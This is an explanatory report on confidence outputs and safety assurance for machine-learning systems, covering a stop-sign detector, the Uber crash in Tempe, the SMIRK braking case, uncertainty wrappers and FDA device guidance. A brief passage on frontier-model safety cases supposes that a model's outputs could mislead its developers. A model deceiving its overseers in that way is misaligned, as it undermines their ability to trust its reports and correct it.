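Two subclauses of ISO/PAS 8800 appear, from their headings, to be relevant to confidence reporting. One covers deriving refined requirements "to manage uncertainty", and the other covers "metrics, measurements and threshold design". The first could refer to uncertainty in a single network output, or to engineers' uncertainty about how the network behaves across its input space. The latter reading fits better with Mickle and Nelson's account, in which developers refine requirements because they cannot compute the probability of an error. The second subclause is about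 a page long, and its thresholds could apply to test results, confidence outputs or both.

Hawkins quotes "shall" requirements from ISO/PAS 8800 on deriving requirements, designing the system, managing data, and verifying and validating the result. None mentions calibration or the network's confidence in its outputs. One requires evidence for confidence that the system has no unintended functions or properties, but this is confidence in the assurance argument. Mickle and Nelson reproduce the specification's list of 12 safety-related properties of AI systems, which includes robustness, predictability and explainability but not calibration.

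The contents list of ISO's final draft of August 2024 shows an annex on architectural and development measures with a heading "Confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification of AI models". The heading is in a group of training measures that also includes data augmentation and saliency maps (pictures of which pixels influenced an output). The annex is informative, which in an ISO document means it contains no requirements. The published edition keeps the annex under the same title, but its shorter contents list does not show the individual measures.

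On the public evidence, a developer can conform to ISO/PAS 8800 without producing confidence outputs, though the paid text may contain a requirement to report or calibrate confidence. According to Hawkins, developers must define sufficient measures to reduce the risk from AI errors and support the effectiveness of those measures with an argument. A developer who names a confidence gate as such a measure would therefore have to show that it catches dangerous errors. This requires evidence of discrimination, and also of calibration if the threshold is meant as a probability.

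### BSI's stop-sign detector

Hawkins applies the specification to a network that finds stop signs in camera images. The safety analysis starts with the acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The engineers use the number of signs a car passes in that distance to work out the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. They then allow for the number of frames in which the sign is visible and the distance the car needs to stop comfortably.

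The result is three safety requirements. The network must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands on the planned path within 80 metres. It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The third requirement covers false detections, which can cause rear-end collisions. Where there is no sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".

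That wording could mean either that at least 99% of frames without a sign must be free of false detections, or that the network must never report a non-existent sign with a confidence above 99%. The first is almost certainly intended, because the surrounding analysis concerns how often false detections happen. A developer who took the second reading would build a different system. Even under the first, a camera running at 30 frames a second could produce 18 false detections a minute, so the car cannot act on single frames.

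Clustered errors are a problem for the 95% figure too. A car at 30 miles an hour covers 80 metres in about six seconds, or 180 frames at the same frame rate. A detector that misses nine scattered frames out of the 180 scores 95% and will do no harm. But a detector that finds 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never finds the other one also scores 95%. The safety analysis began with missed signs, so converting it to missed frames works only if the misses are spread across the signs.

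Hawkins next combines the three requirements into a single measure, mean average precision (mAP), and sets a minimum of 0.90. Testers sort all detections by confidence and go down the list. At each step they calculate the share of detections so far that are correct (precision) and the share of real signs found so far (recall). A detection is correct if its box overlaps the true box closely enough. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall, and mAP is its mean over the object classes.

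Like the AUROC, mAP uses confidence only to rank detections, so a network can score well above 0.90 with badly calibrated confidence. mAP also isn't tied to a single confidence threshold, but the car has to use one. Lowering the threshold finds more real signs but also reports more false ones. Hawkins requires a justification that 0.90 satisfies all three safety requirements, but describes the check only for the sign's position. The use case does not state the confidence at which the car accepts a detection.

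The network must reach 0.90 across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. The data must represent every viable combination of these 1,728. The developers start with about 52,000 images from German roads, remove signs that do not exist in Britain and add artificial rain where there are too few real examples. They also aim for an equal number of images of each sign, which helps the network learn the rare ones. Training on equal numbers can distort the confidence values, because a rare sign then seems as likely as a common one, and the use case has no later step to correct this.

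A separate team assembles the verification data and includes difficult combinations, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. Testers then add increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images. The chosen model keeps its mAP at 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The goal is to spot signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, so someone still has to establish how far a driver can see at that level. If the model falls short, one remedy Hawkins suggests is to let the vehicle operate only up to a certain level of fog.

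Hawkins's use case includes a check for bad images but none for uncertain network outputs. Before an image reaches the network, a separate component can reject it for low light, heavy noise or signs of a damaged camera, and the rejection could trigger a safe state elsewhere in the vehicle. The network's output may still be uncertain for an image that passes, but the component that makes the decisions can wait for more frames before it acts. Calibration would matter if that component treated confidence values as probabilities, but Hawkins specifies no such use, no calibration measure and no confidence gate. The use case does not cover every requirement in the specification, so a real project might add such a gate.

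### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, traces the last seconds from the vehicle's data. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure. Its misreading of the scene was therefore the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 addresses, although the standard's current edition dates from 2022.

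| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
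| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It gave objects in the class "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. The woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but each time the software reclassified her, it lost the evidence of her movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

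The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty. The NTSB gives no confidence values for them, but better values would not have helped unless the software that planned the car's movements had a rule for using them. Even if the label had been "bicycle, 0.40" and perfectly calibrated, the planner would still have predicted a bicycle following its lane. The class "other" worked like an abstention, and the planner predicted that any object in it would stay where it was. A confidence gate that turned every doubtful label into "other" might have made things worse, because it would have led to that prediction more often.

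The software had several seconds in which to respond cautiously. It capped braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 miles an hour needs about 42 metres to stop, which is 2.1 seconds of travel at that speed. When the label stopped alternating between vehicle and other, 2.7 seconds before impact, the car was still more than 50 metres away. If the software had braked for any object near the car's path whose class kept changing, it could have stopped the car in time.

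The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when stopping in time would have required harder braking than it allowed. It then suppressed all emergency braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software still did not brake hard, because its designers allowed hard braking only when it could prevent a collision altogether. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at about 39 miles an hour.

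Uber had relied on the operator as the main safeguard, but the operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It treated classification errors as expected in a system under development, and faulted Uber for not managing the risk. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* asks the federal road safety regulator to require a safety self-assessment before road tests of such systems and to judge whether it includes appropriate safeguards.

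Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to make a collision less severe. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* includes Uber's simulation of the crash, in which the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The revised software also recognised the woman as a pedestrian, so the simulation cannot show how much of the benefit came from a safer response and how much from better classification.

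Tests of the car's factory-fitted emergency braking are more informative. Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because the system's radar could interfere with Uber's own. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard car of the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. An independent back-up could therefore have reduced the harm without any change to Uber's classifier.

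False alarms remain the main argument against a more cautious rule. A car that brakes for every doubtful object will sometimes brake needlessly with traffic close behind. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after the changes, but its cars were then driving at no more than 25 miles an hour. Its statement is therefore weak evidence for a road like the one in Tempe, where the car had been travelling at 45.

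## The safety case for a pedestrian-braking system

Like Uber's engineers, the Swedish researchers and companies that built SMIRK had to weigh needless braking against the risk of hitting someone. SMIRK is an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents its complete safety case, which the group believe was the first fully open one for a machine learning component in a driver-assistance system. ISO 21448 was still a draft at the time, and ISO/PAS 8800 had not appeared. For the machine learning, the group followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method the University of York published in February 2021.

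### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) starts from a safety analysis of the whole system, which engineers carry out separately. It divides the rest of the work into six stages, each of which produces one part of the safety case.

In Stage 1, engineers decide what the component must do for the system to be safe, without yet assuming that it will use machine learning. For example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing. A back-up or a human check can make this requirement less strict, but the engineers must allow for automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

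In Stage 2, the developer turns the requirement into something a test can measure. They must set requirements for performance, such as identifying people with 93% accuracy, and for robustness, such as identifying them in any pose. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes AMLAS requirements as always based on these two properties, but Hawkins and colleagues also allow others, such as interpretability, where they affect safety. A developer could therefore add a calibration requirement, but AMLAS does not make it mandatory.

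Stage 3 covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The developers use one set to build the model and another to test it themselves. A third set, the verification data, stays hidden from them, and the people who collect it look for realistic ways to make the model fail.

The developers train the model in Stage 4 and record their main decisions in a log. In one of the guidance's sample entries, they set a classification threshold to keep false positives in the development data below a certain number. In Stage 5, the model is tested on the verification data, and the safety case must show that verification was independent of development. Mathematical proof can supplement or replace the tests.

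In Stage 6, the developer integrates the model into the full system. The system must monitor the model's outputs and internal states for errors, and must stay acceptably safe when the model makes the errors the developer predicted. A note on this stage mentions that a model can sometimes report its confidence to the system. Notes in AMLAS only clarify the guidance, so a developer can follow all six stages without producing a confidence output.

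### SMIRK's requirements and design

Borg and colleagues kept the driving conditions simple. SMIRK has to work on a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright.

The safety analysis of SMIRK found two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake when no pedestrian is there, which is called ghost braking. The analysis rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it. When its detection is uncertain, SMIRK therefore leaves the braking to the driver.

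SMIRK's developers set numerical limits on misses and false detections. They took the 93% accuracy figure from the example in AMLAS and checked by experiment that it suited SMIRK. IEC 61508 would have required them to start from a tolerable rate of harm, but SMIRK's safety case contains no such calculation.

SMIRK makes its decision in several steps:

1. The radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds.
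2. A neural network called YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian in the camera image and gives each box it draws a confidence value.
3. If the value is above 0.448, the detector reports a pedestrian.
4. A monitor checks whether the part of the image inside the box resembles the training data.
5. A set of simple rules rejects impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
6. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes at full force.

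The 0.448 threshold is a confidence gate. According to the development log, the group chose it because, at that value, the detector made about one false detection per 1,000 images on a held-out part of the development data, which was the limit they had set. A detection at 0.448 does not necessarily have a 44.8% chance of being right. Borg and colleagues report no calibration test, but they did not need one to justify the threshold because they based it on error counts.

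That justification holds only if new images produce errors at the same rate. The same threshold let through 4.2 false detections per 1,000 images on the developers' own test data and 2.1 on the verification data. This is probably because the only other objects in the development data were cylinders, while the later sets contained cones, spheres, cubes and pyramids.

The monitor handles such unfamiliar objects. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Because it has learned only from the training data, it rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK rejects a detection when the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, and then ignores that object for the rest of the encounter. The monitor works poorly at close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 metres away.

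### The monitor and the construction worker

Engineers from a company that had not developed the model ran the verification tests, on 208,884 simulated images.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images, within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
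| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector easily met the limit on false detections with the monitor but failed it alone. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. However, their written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of five-frame runs, while their test used a limit of 3%. With the monitor, SMIRK had two or more misses in 2.3% of runs, so it failed the requirement as written.

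The monitor also made misses far more common. Within 80 metres it removed 307 false detections but also rejected 2,762 correct ones, or nine for every false one. It cannot reduce misses, because it checks only detections the network has already made. The ratio would be different on a real road, since about 97% of the test images showed a pedestrian and a car's radar finds many objects that are not people.

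The verification data contained three simulated people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The monitor rejected 2,762 correct detections, of which 2,546 were of the construction worker. The training data had included two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, but nobody dressed for road work. On the developers' own test data, which also showed people in ordinary clothes, the monitor had rejected only 21 correct detections.

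Each person appears in roughly the same number of images, so SMIRK with its monitor missed the construction worker in about 9% of the images within 50 metres. That is above the 7% limit, which the group checked for all pedestrians together and for children, but not for the construction worker. They discuss the detector's weaknesses with children, whom it often missed beyond 80 metres, and with people partly outside the picture. They do not mention the construction worker, although SMIRK is supposed to recognise road workers.

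The group then tested the complete system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, four of them with the construction worker. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 and prevented a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. The group also ran 13 scenarios with shapes, then repeated them with slightly altered numbers, and SMIRK never braked. Even if these 26 runs were independent, they would show only that the rate of ghost braking for such shapes is below about 11%.

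Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits in their work. The simulator contains only the objects people add to it, so the model was exposed to far fewer kinds of harmless objects than a real camera would record. All pedestrians had the same radar signature. The group did not study how the safety case would transfer to a real car, and warns that SMIRK should never be used in one. The group also found that companies were reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest liability, which may help explain why complete safety cases are rarely public.

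### Uncertainty wrappers

SMIRK's confidence values are useful only for comparison with a threshold. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, have developed an "uncertainty wrapper", a separate program that attaches to each output an error bound supported by test data. The wrapper needs no access to the model's internals. It builds on *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018), which distinguishes three sources of uncertainty: the limits of the model itself, poor input such as an image blurred by rain, and use outside the conditions the developers planned for.

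*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) explains how to build an uncertainty wrapper. The developers choose factors that the system can measure in use, such as rain and the distance to a pedestrian. An algorithm sorts example cases by these factors into groups with similar error rates, such as "heavy rain, beyond 15 metres". The developers then count the model's errors in each group on fresh data and calculate an upper bound on the group's error rate. In use, the wrapper measures the factors, finds the matching group and reports that group's bound. It also estimates the chance that the system is outside its planned conditions, for example by checking its GPS position, and adjusts the result.

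If a group contains 3,000 independent test cases and no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on its error rate, with 95% confidence. Three errors would raise the bound to about 0.26%. The wrapper turns this performance uncertainty into a confidence output by assigning the group's bound to every member. Two images in the same group receive the same bound even if one shows a pedestrian clearly and the other does not, so the wrapper's discrimination depends on how well the groups separate easy cases from hard ones.

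The groups have hard cutoffs, so the bound may jump when a pedestrian moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away. Gerber and colleagues tested five smoother methods on simulated images of pedestrians. Averaging many sets of groups (a random forest) was the most promising by Brier score, but the smoother methods were harder to interpret and took more computation.

The fresh data must represent the conditions of use, or the bound can fail. Suppose that none of the 3,000 cases showed anyone in a high-visibility jacket, and the system later works beside road crews. If clothing is not one of the measured factors, the wrapper will still report 0.1%. The bound can also fail if a faulty rain sensor puts images in the wrong group. Retraining the model invalidates the bound too, because the developers counted the old model's errors.

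At 95% confidence, each bound has up to a 5% chance of falling below the true error rate, so in a wrapper with 20 groups, one bound may well be too low. The developers can choose a higher confidence level, but they then need more test cases to get the same bound.

Neighbouring frames are a problem here too, because the bound assumes independent cases. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) uses a German collection of traffic-sign images in which each sign appears in about 30 consecutive frames. 3,000 images from such a collection would show only about 100 signs. If the model recognises each sign in all of its frames or in none, the bound is about 3% instead of 0.1%.

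The same problem arises when a system combines several frames during operation. If five frames agree on a sign and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, multiplying those chances gives 0.001%. But if the frames share a cause of error, such as dirt on the lens, the true figure could be close to 10%. Using the lowest of the five error estimates tends to select an overconfident one, while using the highest can be so cautious that the extra frames bring no benefit.

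Groß and colleagues instead add facts about the whole sequence to the factors that define the groups. These include the share of frames that agree with the current answer and the number of different answers so far. That number would have risen in Tempe as Uber's software kept relabelling the woman. In the researchers' tests, combining frames made the model more accurate, and the added factors improved the uncertainty estimates. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, later applied a wrapper to flow cytometry, a laboratory method for analysing cells, so that users could decide how much to rely on each result.

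A developer who cites such a bound in a safety case must justify it. Hawkins and colleagues advise using AMLAS together with broader standards, including UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products. UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole product but sets no performance thresholds, so the developer must argue both that the bound is valid and that 0.1% is low enough. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the case still hold in service. For a wrapper, a natural indicator would be the error rate among outputs with a bound of 0.1%. To count those errors, the developer must find out what was really there, for example by comparing a distant view of an object with a later, closer one.

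### How much to believe the argument

An assessor can accept every number in SMIRK's test results and still doubt that SMIRK is safe. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) treats this doubt as a matter of argument confidence and examines it with a method from 2011 that separates the argument for safety from the reasons to believe it. The assessor marks each point where the case relies on an assertion about the context (such as the description of the road), the quality of a piece of evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim.

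Burton and Herd then grade the doubt at each point on a four-level scale. Level 1 covers randomness in the world, and level 2 covers the statistical uncertainty of a measurement, such as the width of a confidence interval. Level 3 concerns whether the evidence is complete and valid, and level 4 whether anyone understands the situation well enough to know what evidence to collect. SMIRK's 208,884 verification images leave little doubt at level 2. But they show only three people, so at level 3 an assessor would seriously doubt that they represent pedestrians in general, and more images of the same three people would not reduce that doubt.

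One of Burton and Herd's examples is a pedestrian detector with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, much like SMIRK's. They point out that developers cannot define an unfamiliar input without first defining a familiar one, which is hard when nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. SMIRK's testers, for example, counted the construction worker as an ordinary pedestrian, but the monitor often flagged him as unfamiliar. Burton and Herd add that unfamiliar inputs are rare, which makes a monitor hard to test. They also note that these inputs may not be the main cause of a model's errors, in which case even an excellent monitor might do little for safety.

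A safety case also needs further evidence to rely on softmax values, because the training data are often too limited or too different from the conditions of use.

Some researchers have tried to quantify confidence in a safety argument by assigning a probability or degree of belief to each part of the case and combining these into a score for the whole. Burton and Herd object that the method needs reliable values for the parts, but these values are themselves uncertain and depend on judgement. If experts give a value of 95%, for example, an assessor could ask how confident they are in that figure, then how confident they are in that answer, and so on indefinitely.

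The rule for combining the values matters as much as the values. Suppose a case needs ten claims to be true and experts are 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. If they all depend on the same assumption, such as the realism of the simulator, the chance could be as high as 95%. If no two of them can be false together, it is only 50%. To choose among these figures, the experts would have to know how the claims are related, which is often what they understand least.

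Numbers can still help an assessor see which claim matters most and whether new evidence has changed anyone's confidence. But a single score of 60% could obscure the fact that one claim, about the training data, is weak while nine others are strong. Burton and Herd recommend combining measurements with written reasoning and restricting the conditions of use where doubts remain. Developers can relax the restrictions as they gain experience, and must reconsider the safety case if evidence from service contradicts it.

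### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers can also write safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company assesses catastrophic and other systemic risks, mainly for models it has released.

In a safety case built on such an assessment, the model's stated confidence would be weak support for claims about catastrophic risk. If a model's output gives 99% confidence that it could not help anyone cause a catastrophe, developers do not have 3,000 comparable cases to check the figure against. The figure is also not independent evidence, because if the model's outputs mislead developers about other things, they could be misleading about this too.

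A model's stated confidence could support a narrower claim, such as that the model declines to answer the medical questions it would probably get wrong. Testers could check this on thousands of questions with known answers. They would have to report, for each group of patients, how many wrong answers the model still gives and how many correct ones it withholds, because a group that fares as badly as SMIRK's construction worker might not show up in an overall figure.

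## Predictive medical devices at the FDA

When a medical device predicts disease, a doctor or nurse often makes the decision, so the device's confidence output helps the patient only if the doctor or nurse understands it. In the United States, the manufacturer usually needs FDA authorisation before selling such a device, and must show that the device is safe and effective or that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

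The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) contains the agency's draft recommendations for these applications. The agency issued the draft on 7 January 2025, marked it as not for implementation, and asked for comments by 7 April. The final version, like other FDA guidance, will not be binding. MedTech Dive reported that the agency planned to finish the document in fiscal 2026 only if resources allowed. It is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The FDA (2026) released a separate discussion paper on generative AI in August.

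### Accuracy figures and confidence outputs

Most of the draft's requests about uncertainty concern performance uncertainty. Only a few concern the confidence attached to one patient's result.

| What the manufacturer should provide | Main reader | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals on all performance estimates | Users | Performance uncertainty |
| Results for subgroups and at each operating point | Users | Measured performance |
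| The uncertainty in the reference standard | FDA reviewers | Performance uncertainty |
| Tests of how much an output varies when repeated, where feasible | FDA reviewers | Stability of the output |
| An explanation of any calibration of the model output | FDA reviewers | Confidence output |
| Calibration analysis, for some devices that predict the course of a disease | FDA reviewers | Confidence output |
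| An explanation of metrics or visualisations that give context to an output | Users | Confidence output, if the device shows one |
| The "statistical confidence level of predictions" | The public | Unclear |

An operating point is the threshold at which a device turns its internal score into a positive result. If users can choose between operating points, the draft recommends that the labelling describe the performance at each one and explain how to tell which is in use. A hospital can use these figures to choose an operating point, but they do not show a doctor whether one patient's result is more doubtful than another's.

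Under the FDA's recommendations, a manufacturer should set its performance goals before the study and generally cannot base its main analysis on a point estimate alone. It can instead check whether the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is above the goal. The FDA also warns that several measurements from one patient are not independent, and that ignoring this can make the interval too narrow. Treating neighbouring video frames as separate trials has the same effect in tests of driving systems.

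The draft's direct request about model calibration is much weaker. It asks for "an explanation of any calibration of the model output", so a manufacturer that has not calibrated its model has nothing to explain. The draft also places this explanation in the software description for reviewers and does not list it in the recommended labelling. Elsewhere, the draft uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean the regular adjustment of a device by its users.

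The form of a device's output may affect whether reviewers see a test of its calibration. For a device that reports a patient's risk as a continuous score, the draft suggests several methods, including a calibration plot, which compares predicted risk with the observed frequency of disease. For a device that sorts patients into risk bands, it suggests comparing their risk before and after the result. For a yes-or-no device, it suggests sensitivity, specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the device correctly clears) and similar measures. If a network computes a probability of 0.93 for one patient and 0.51 for another, and the device reports both as positive, none of these measures would test those probabilities. A manufacturer may therefore face fewer questions about the probability if its device doesn't report it.

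The draft separately says that information on the uncertainty of outputs helps reviewers interpret them, and suggests measuring how much an output varies. In a repeatability study, the same operator measures the same patient several times with the same device. In a reproducibility study, the operator or device changes. With a phone-based skin analyser, rotating the image slightly or changing the light might move the score for the same mole from 0.71 to 0.55. A device that gives 0.71 every time can still be badly calibrated, because a repeatability study does not compare the score with the diagnosis.

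### The FDA's sample device

The request for the "statistical confidence level of predictions" appears in the section on public summaries. The phrase could mean the confidence in each prediction or the confidence intervals around the device's accuracy. The draft ends with a sample summary for an invented device, in which all the uncertainty figures are confidence intervals around accuracy.

The hypothetical device screens for "Disease X" with a 10-second recording of the heart's electrical activity. It gives one of three outputs, without a probability: the disease is present and the patient needs further evaluation, the disease is "not likely" but the doctor should use clinical judgement, or the recording failed a quality check. In a study of 25,000 patients, 20% of whom had the disease, the device had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83%.

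Of the patients with a positive result, 55% had the disease. Of those with a negative result, 95% did not. The wording of the outputs suggests that positive results are the more certain ones, because the disease's presence is stated as a fact and its absence is hedged. The positive output does refer the patient for further tests, which limits the harm. The summary reports both percentages, so a doctor who looks them up can treat 55% as the confidence in every positive result.

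As with the melanoma detector, the figure falls where the disease is rarer, to 21% in a clinic where one patient in 20 has it. The summary states the 20% assumption, but a doctor in a clinic with a different rate has to redo the calculation.

The draft's example of a model card, a short standard description of a model, has entries for accuracy, known failures and the precision of outputs, but none for confidence in an individual result. The FDA does not require a model card, and manufacturers may add to the example.

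If a device shows a confidence score or a heatmap, the draft recommends explaining it in the labelling. The appendix on transparency warns that explanatory tools and visualisations can "significantly mislead users" if the manufacturer has not designed and tested them well. Another appendix suggests testing whether users can find information, understand it and apply it in a real clinical decision. It says misinterpretation is a greater risk when users have little training or must act urgently. The FDA notes that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, likewise ranks information for users below safe design and protective measures.

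The FDA often evaluates devices that assist doctors by looking at the doctor and device together. In a reader study, doctors interpret the same kind of images with and without the device, and the manufacturer compares their accuracy. To show whether a confidence score helps, the study would need to compare doctors who use the device with the score to doctors who use it without the score. Comparing the device with no device would not separate the effect of the score from the effect of the device's diagnosis.

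### Principles, reporting rules and public summaries

The emphasis on the doctor and device together comes from *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, ten principles that the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator published in 2021. The seventh is about the performance of the "Human-AI Team". Under the sixth, developers should consider uncertainty and variability in a device's inputs and outputs. None of the ten mentions calibration or sets tests or limits.

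TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, is more explicit. Collins, Moons and colleagues published its 27-item checklist in 2024. Researchers should specify how they evaluated a model, such as by its discrimination, calibration and clinical usefulness, and should report performance with confidence intervals. This covers both uncertainty about performance and the quality of the predicted risks. But the guideline applies to what researchers write in a paper. A paper about a badly calibrated model can comply if it reports the problem, and a manufacturer can sell a device without publishing a paper.

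The FDA's summaries often give the public little information about a device. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 items of information. The average score was 3.3, and more than half of the summaries reported no performance measure. The study does not count how many devices have published calibration results, but a summary that omits even sensitivity is unlikely to include a calibration plot.

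### IDx-DR and the patients it does not grade

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks images of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can cause blindness. In 2018 it became the first device the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor reviewing the image. It reports that it detected more than mild disease, that it did not, or that the images were not good enough to assess. It gives no probability, so the report of inadequate images is its only confidence output.

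A separate algorithm issues the refusal after checking focus, colour, exposure and whether the photographs show the right part of the retina. It does not measure the diagnostic algorithm's confidence. A sharp photograph of a borderline case passes the check and gets the same kind of output as an obvious case, either "detected" or "not detected".

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR at ten US primary care sites. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images, and three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote. The manufacturer paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software and kept the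 results from the manufacturer until the end.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Share of patients IDx-DR could grade | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its sensitivity endpoint of 85%. The point estimate did, but the lower end of the confidence interval is below 85%. The formal test was against a sensitivity of 75%, which the trial clearly ruled out. The difference matters because the 2025 draft asks manufacturers to judge success by the interval.

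The sensitivity and specificity describe only the 819 patients who had both a reference grading and a result from IDx-DR. They exclude another 33 patients who had a reference grading but whom the system classed as ungradable, 10 of whom had more than mild disease. These 33 lowered the trial's reported share of gradable patients. The trial's published worst-case analysis covers a different group, the 40 patients without a reference grading.

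The trial's raw counts show how much the results depend on how refusals are handled. The first row below differs slightly from the main results, which came from a statistical model that also corrected specificity for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients.

| How the 33 refusals count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| As wrong answers | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |
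| As referrals to an eye specialist | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |

Whether it is safe for IDx-DR to abstain depends on what the clinic does next, which the accuracy figures do not show. If the clinic refers every patient whom the device cannot grade, the abstentions cause no missed disease but lead to 23 unnecessary referrals. If the clinic sends those patients home without follow-up, ten people with disease go undetected.

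The 2025 draft addresses this problem with two imaginary skin analysers, A and B, that use the same diagnostic model. A rejects more photographs as poor, but some of these are good pictures of difficult cases, so A looks more accurate than B. The FDA recommends that manufacturers report the share of rejected cases and repeat the analysis as if the model had got all of them wrong, as in the second row of the table. The FDA's own sample summary does not follow this advice, because it omits how often the invented heart device rejects a recording.

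Requiring a minimum share of gradable patients also discourages a manufacturer from raising its accuracy figures by having the device refuse difficult cases. The primary endpoints for a later version of IDx-DR included this share, along with sensitivity and specificity, according to *IDx-DR v2.3*, a summary by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics. The manufacturer tested that version on data from 850 participants in the original trial.

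The 96.1% also depends on how much effort staff put into getting acceptable photographs. In the trial, they could retake rejected photographs, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try again. Only 65% of patients had their photographs accepted on the first attempt, and 24% needed the drops.

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the system at a diabetes hospital in Germany, where staff used no eye drops and could not retake photographs that the system had rejected. IDx-DR graded 555 of the 875 patients (63.4%). It rejected the photographs of 26.1%, and staff could not get a full set of images from the other 10.5%.

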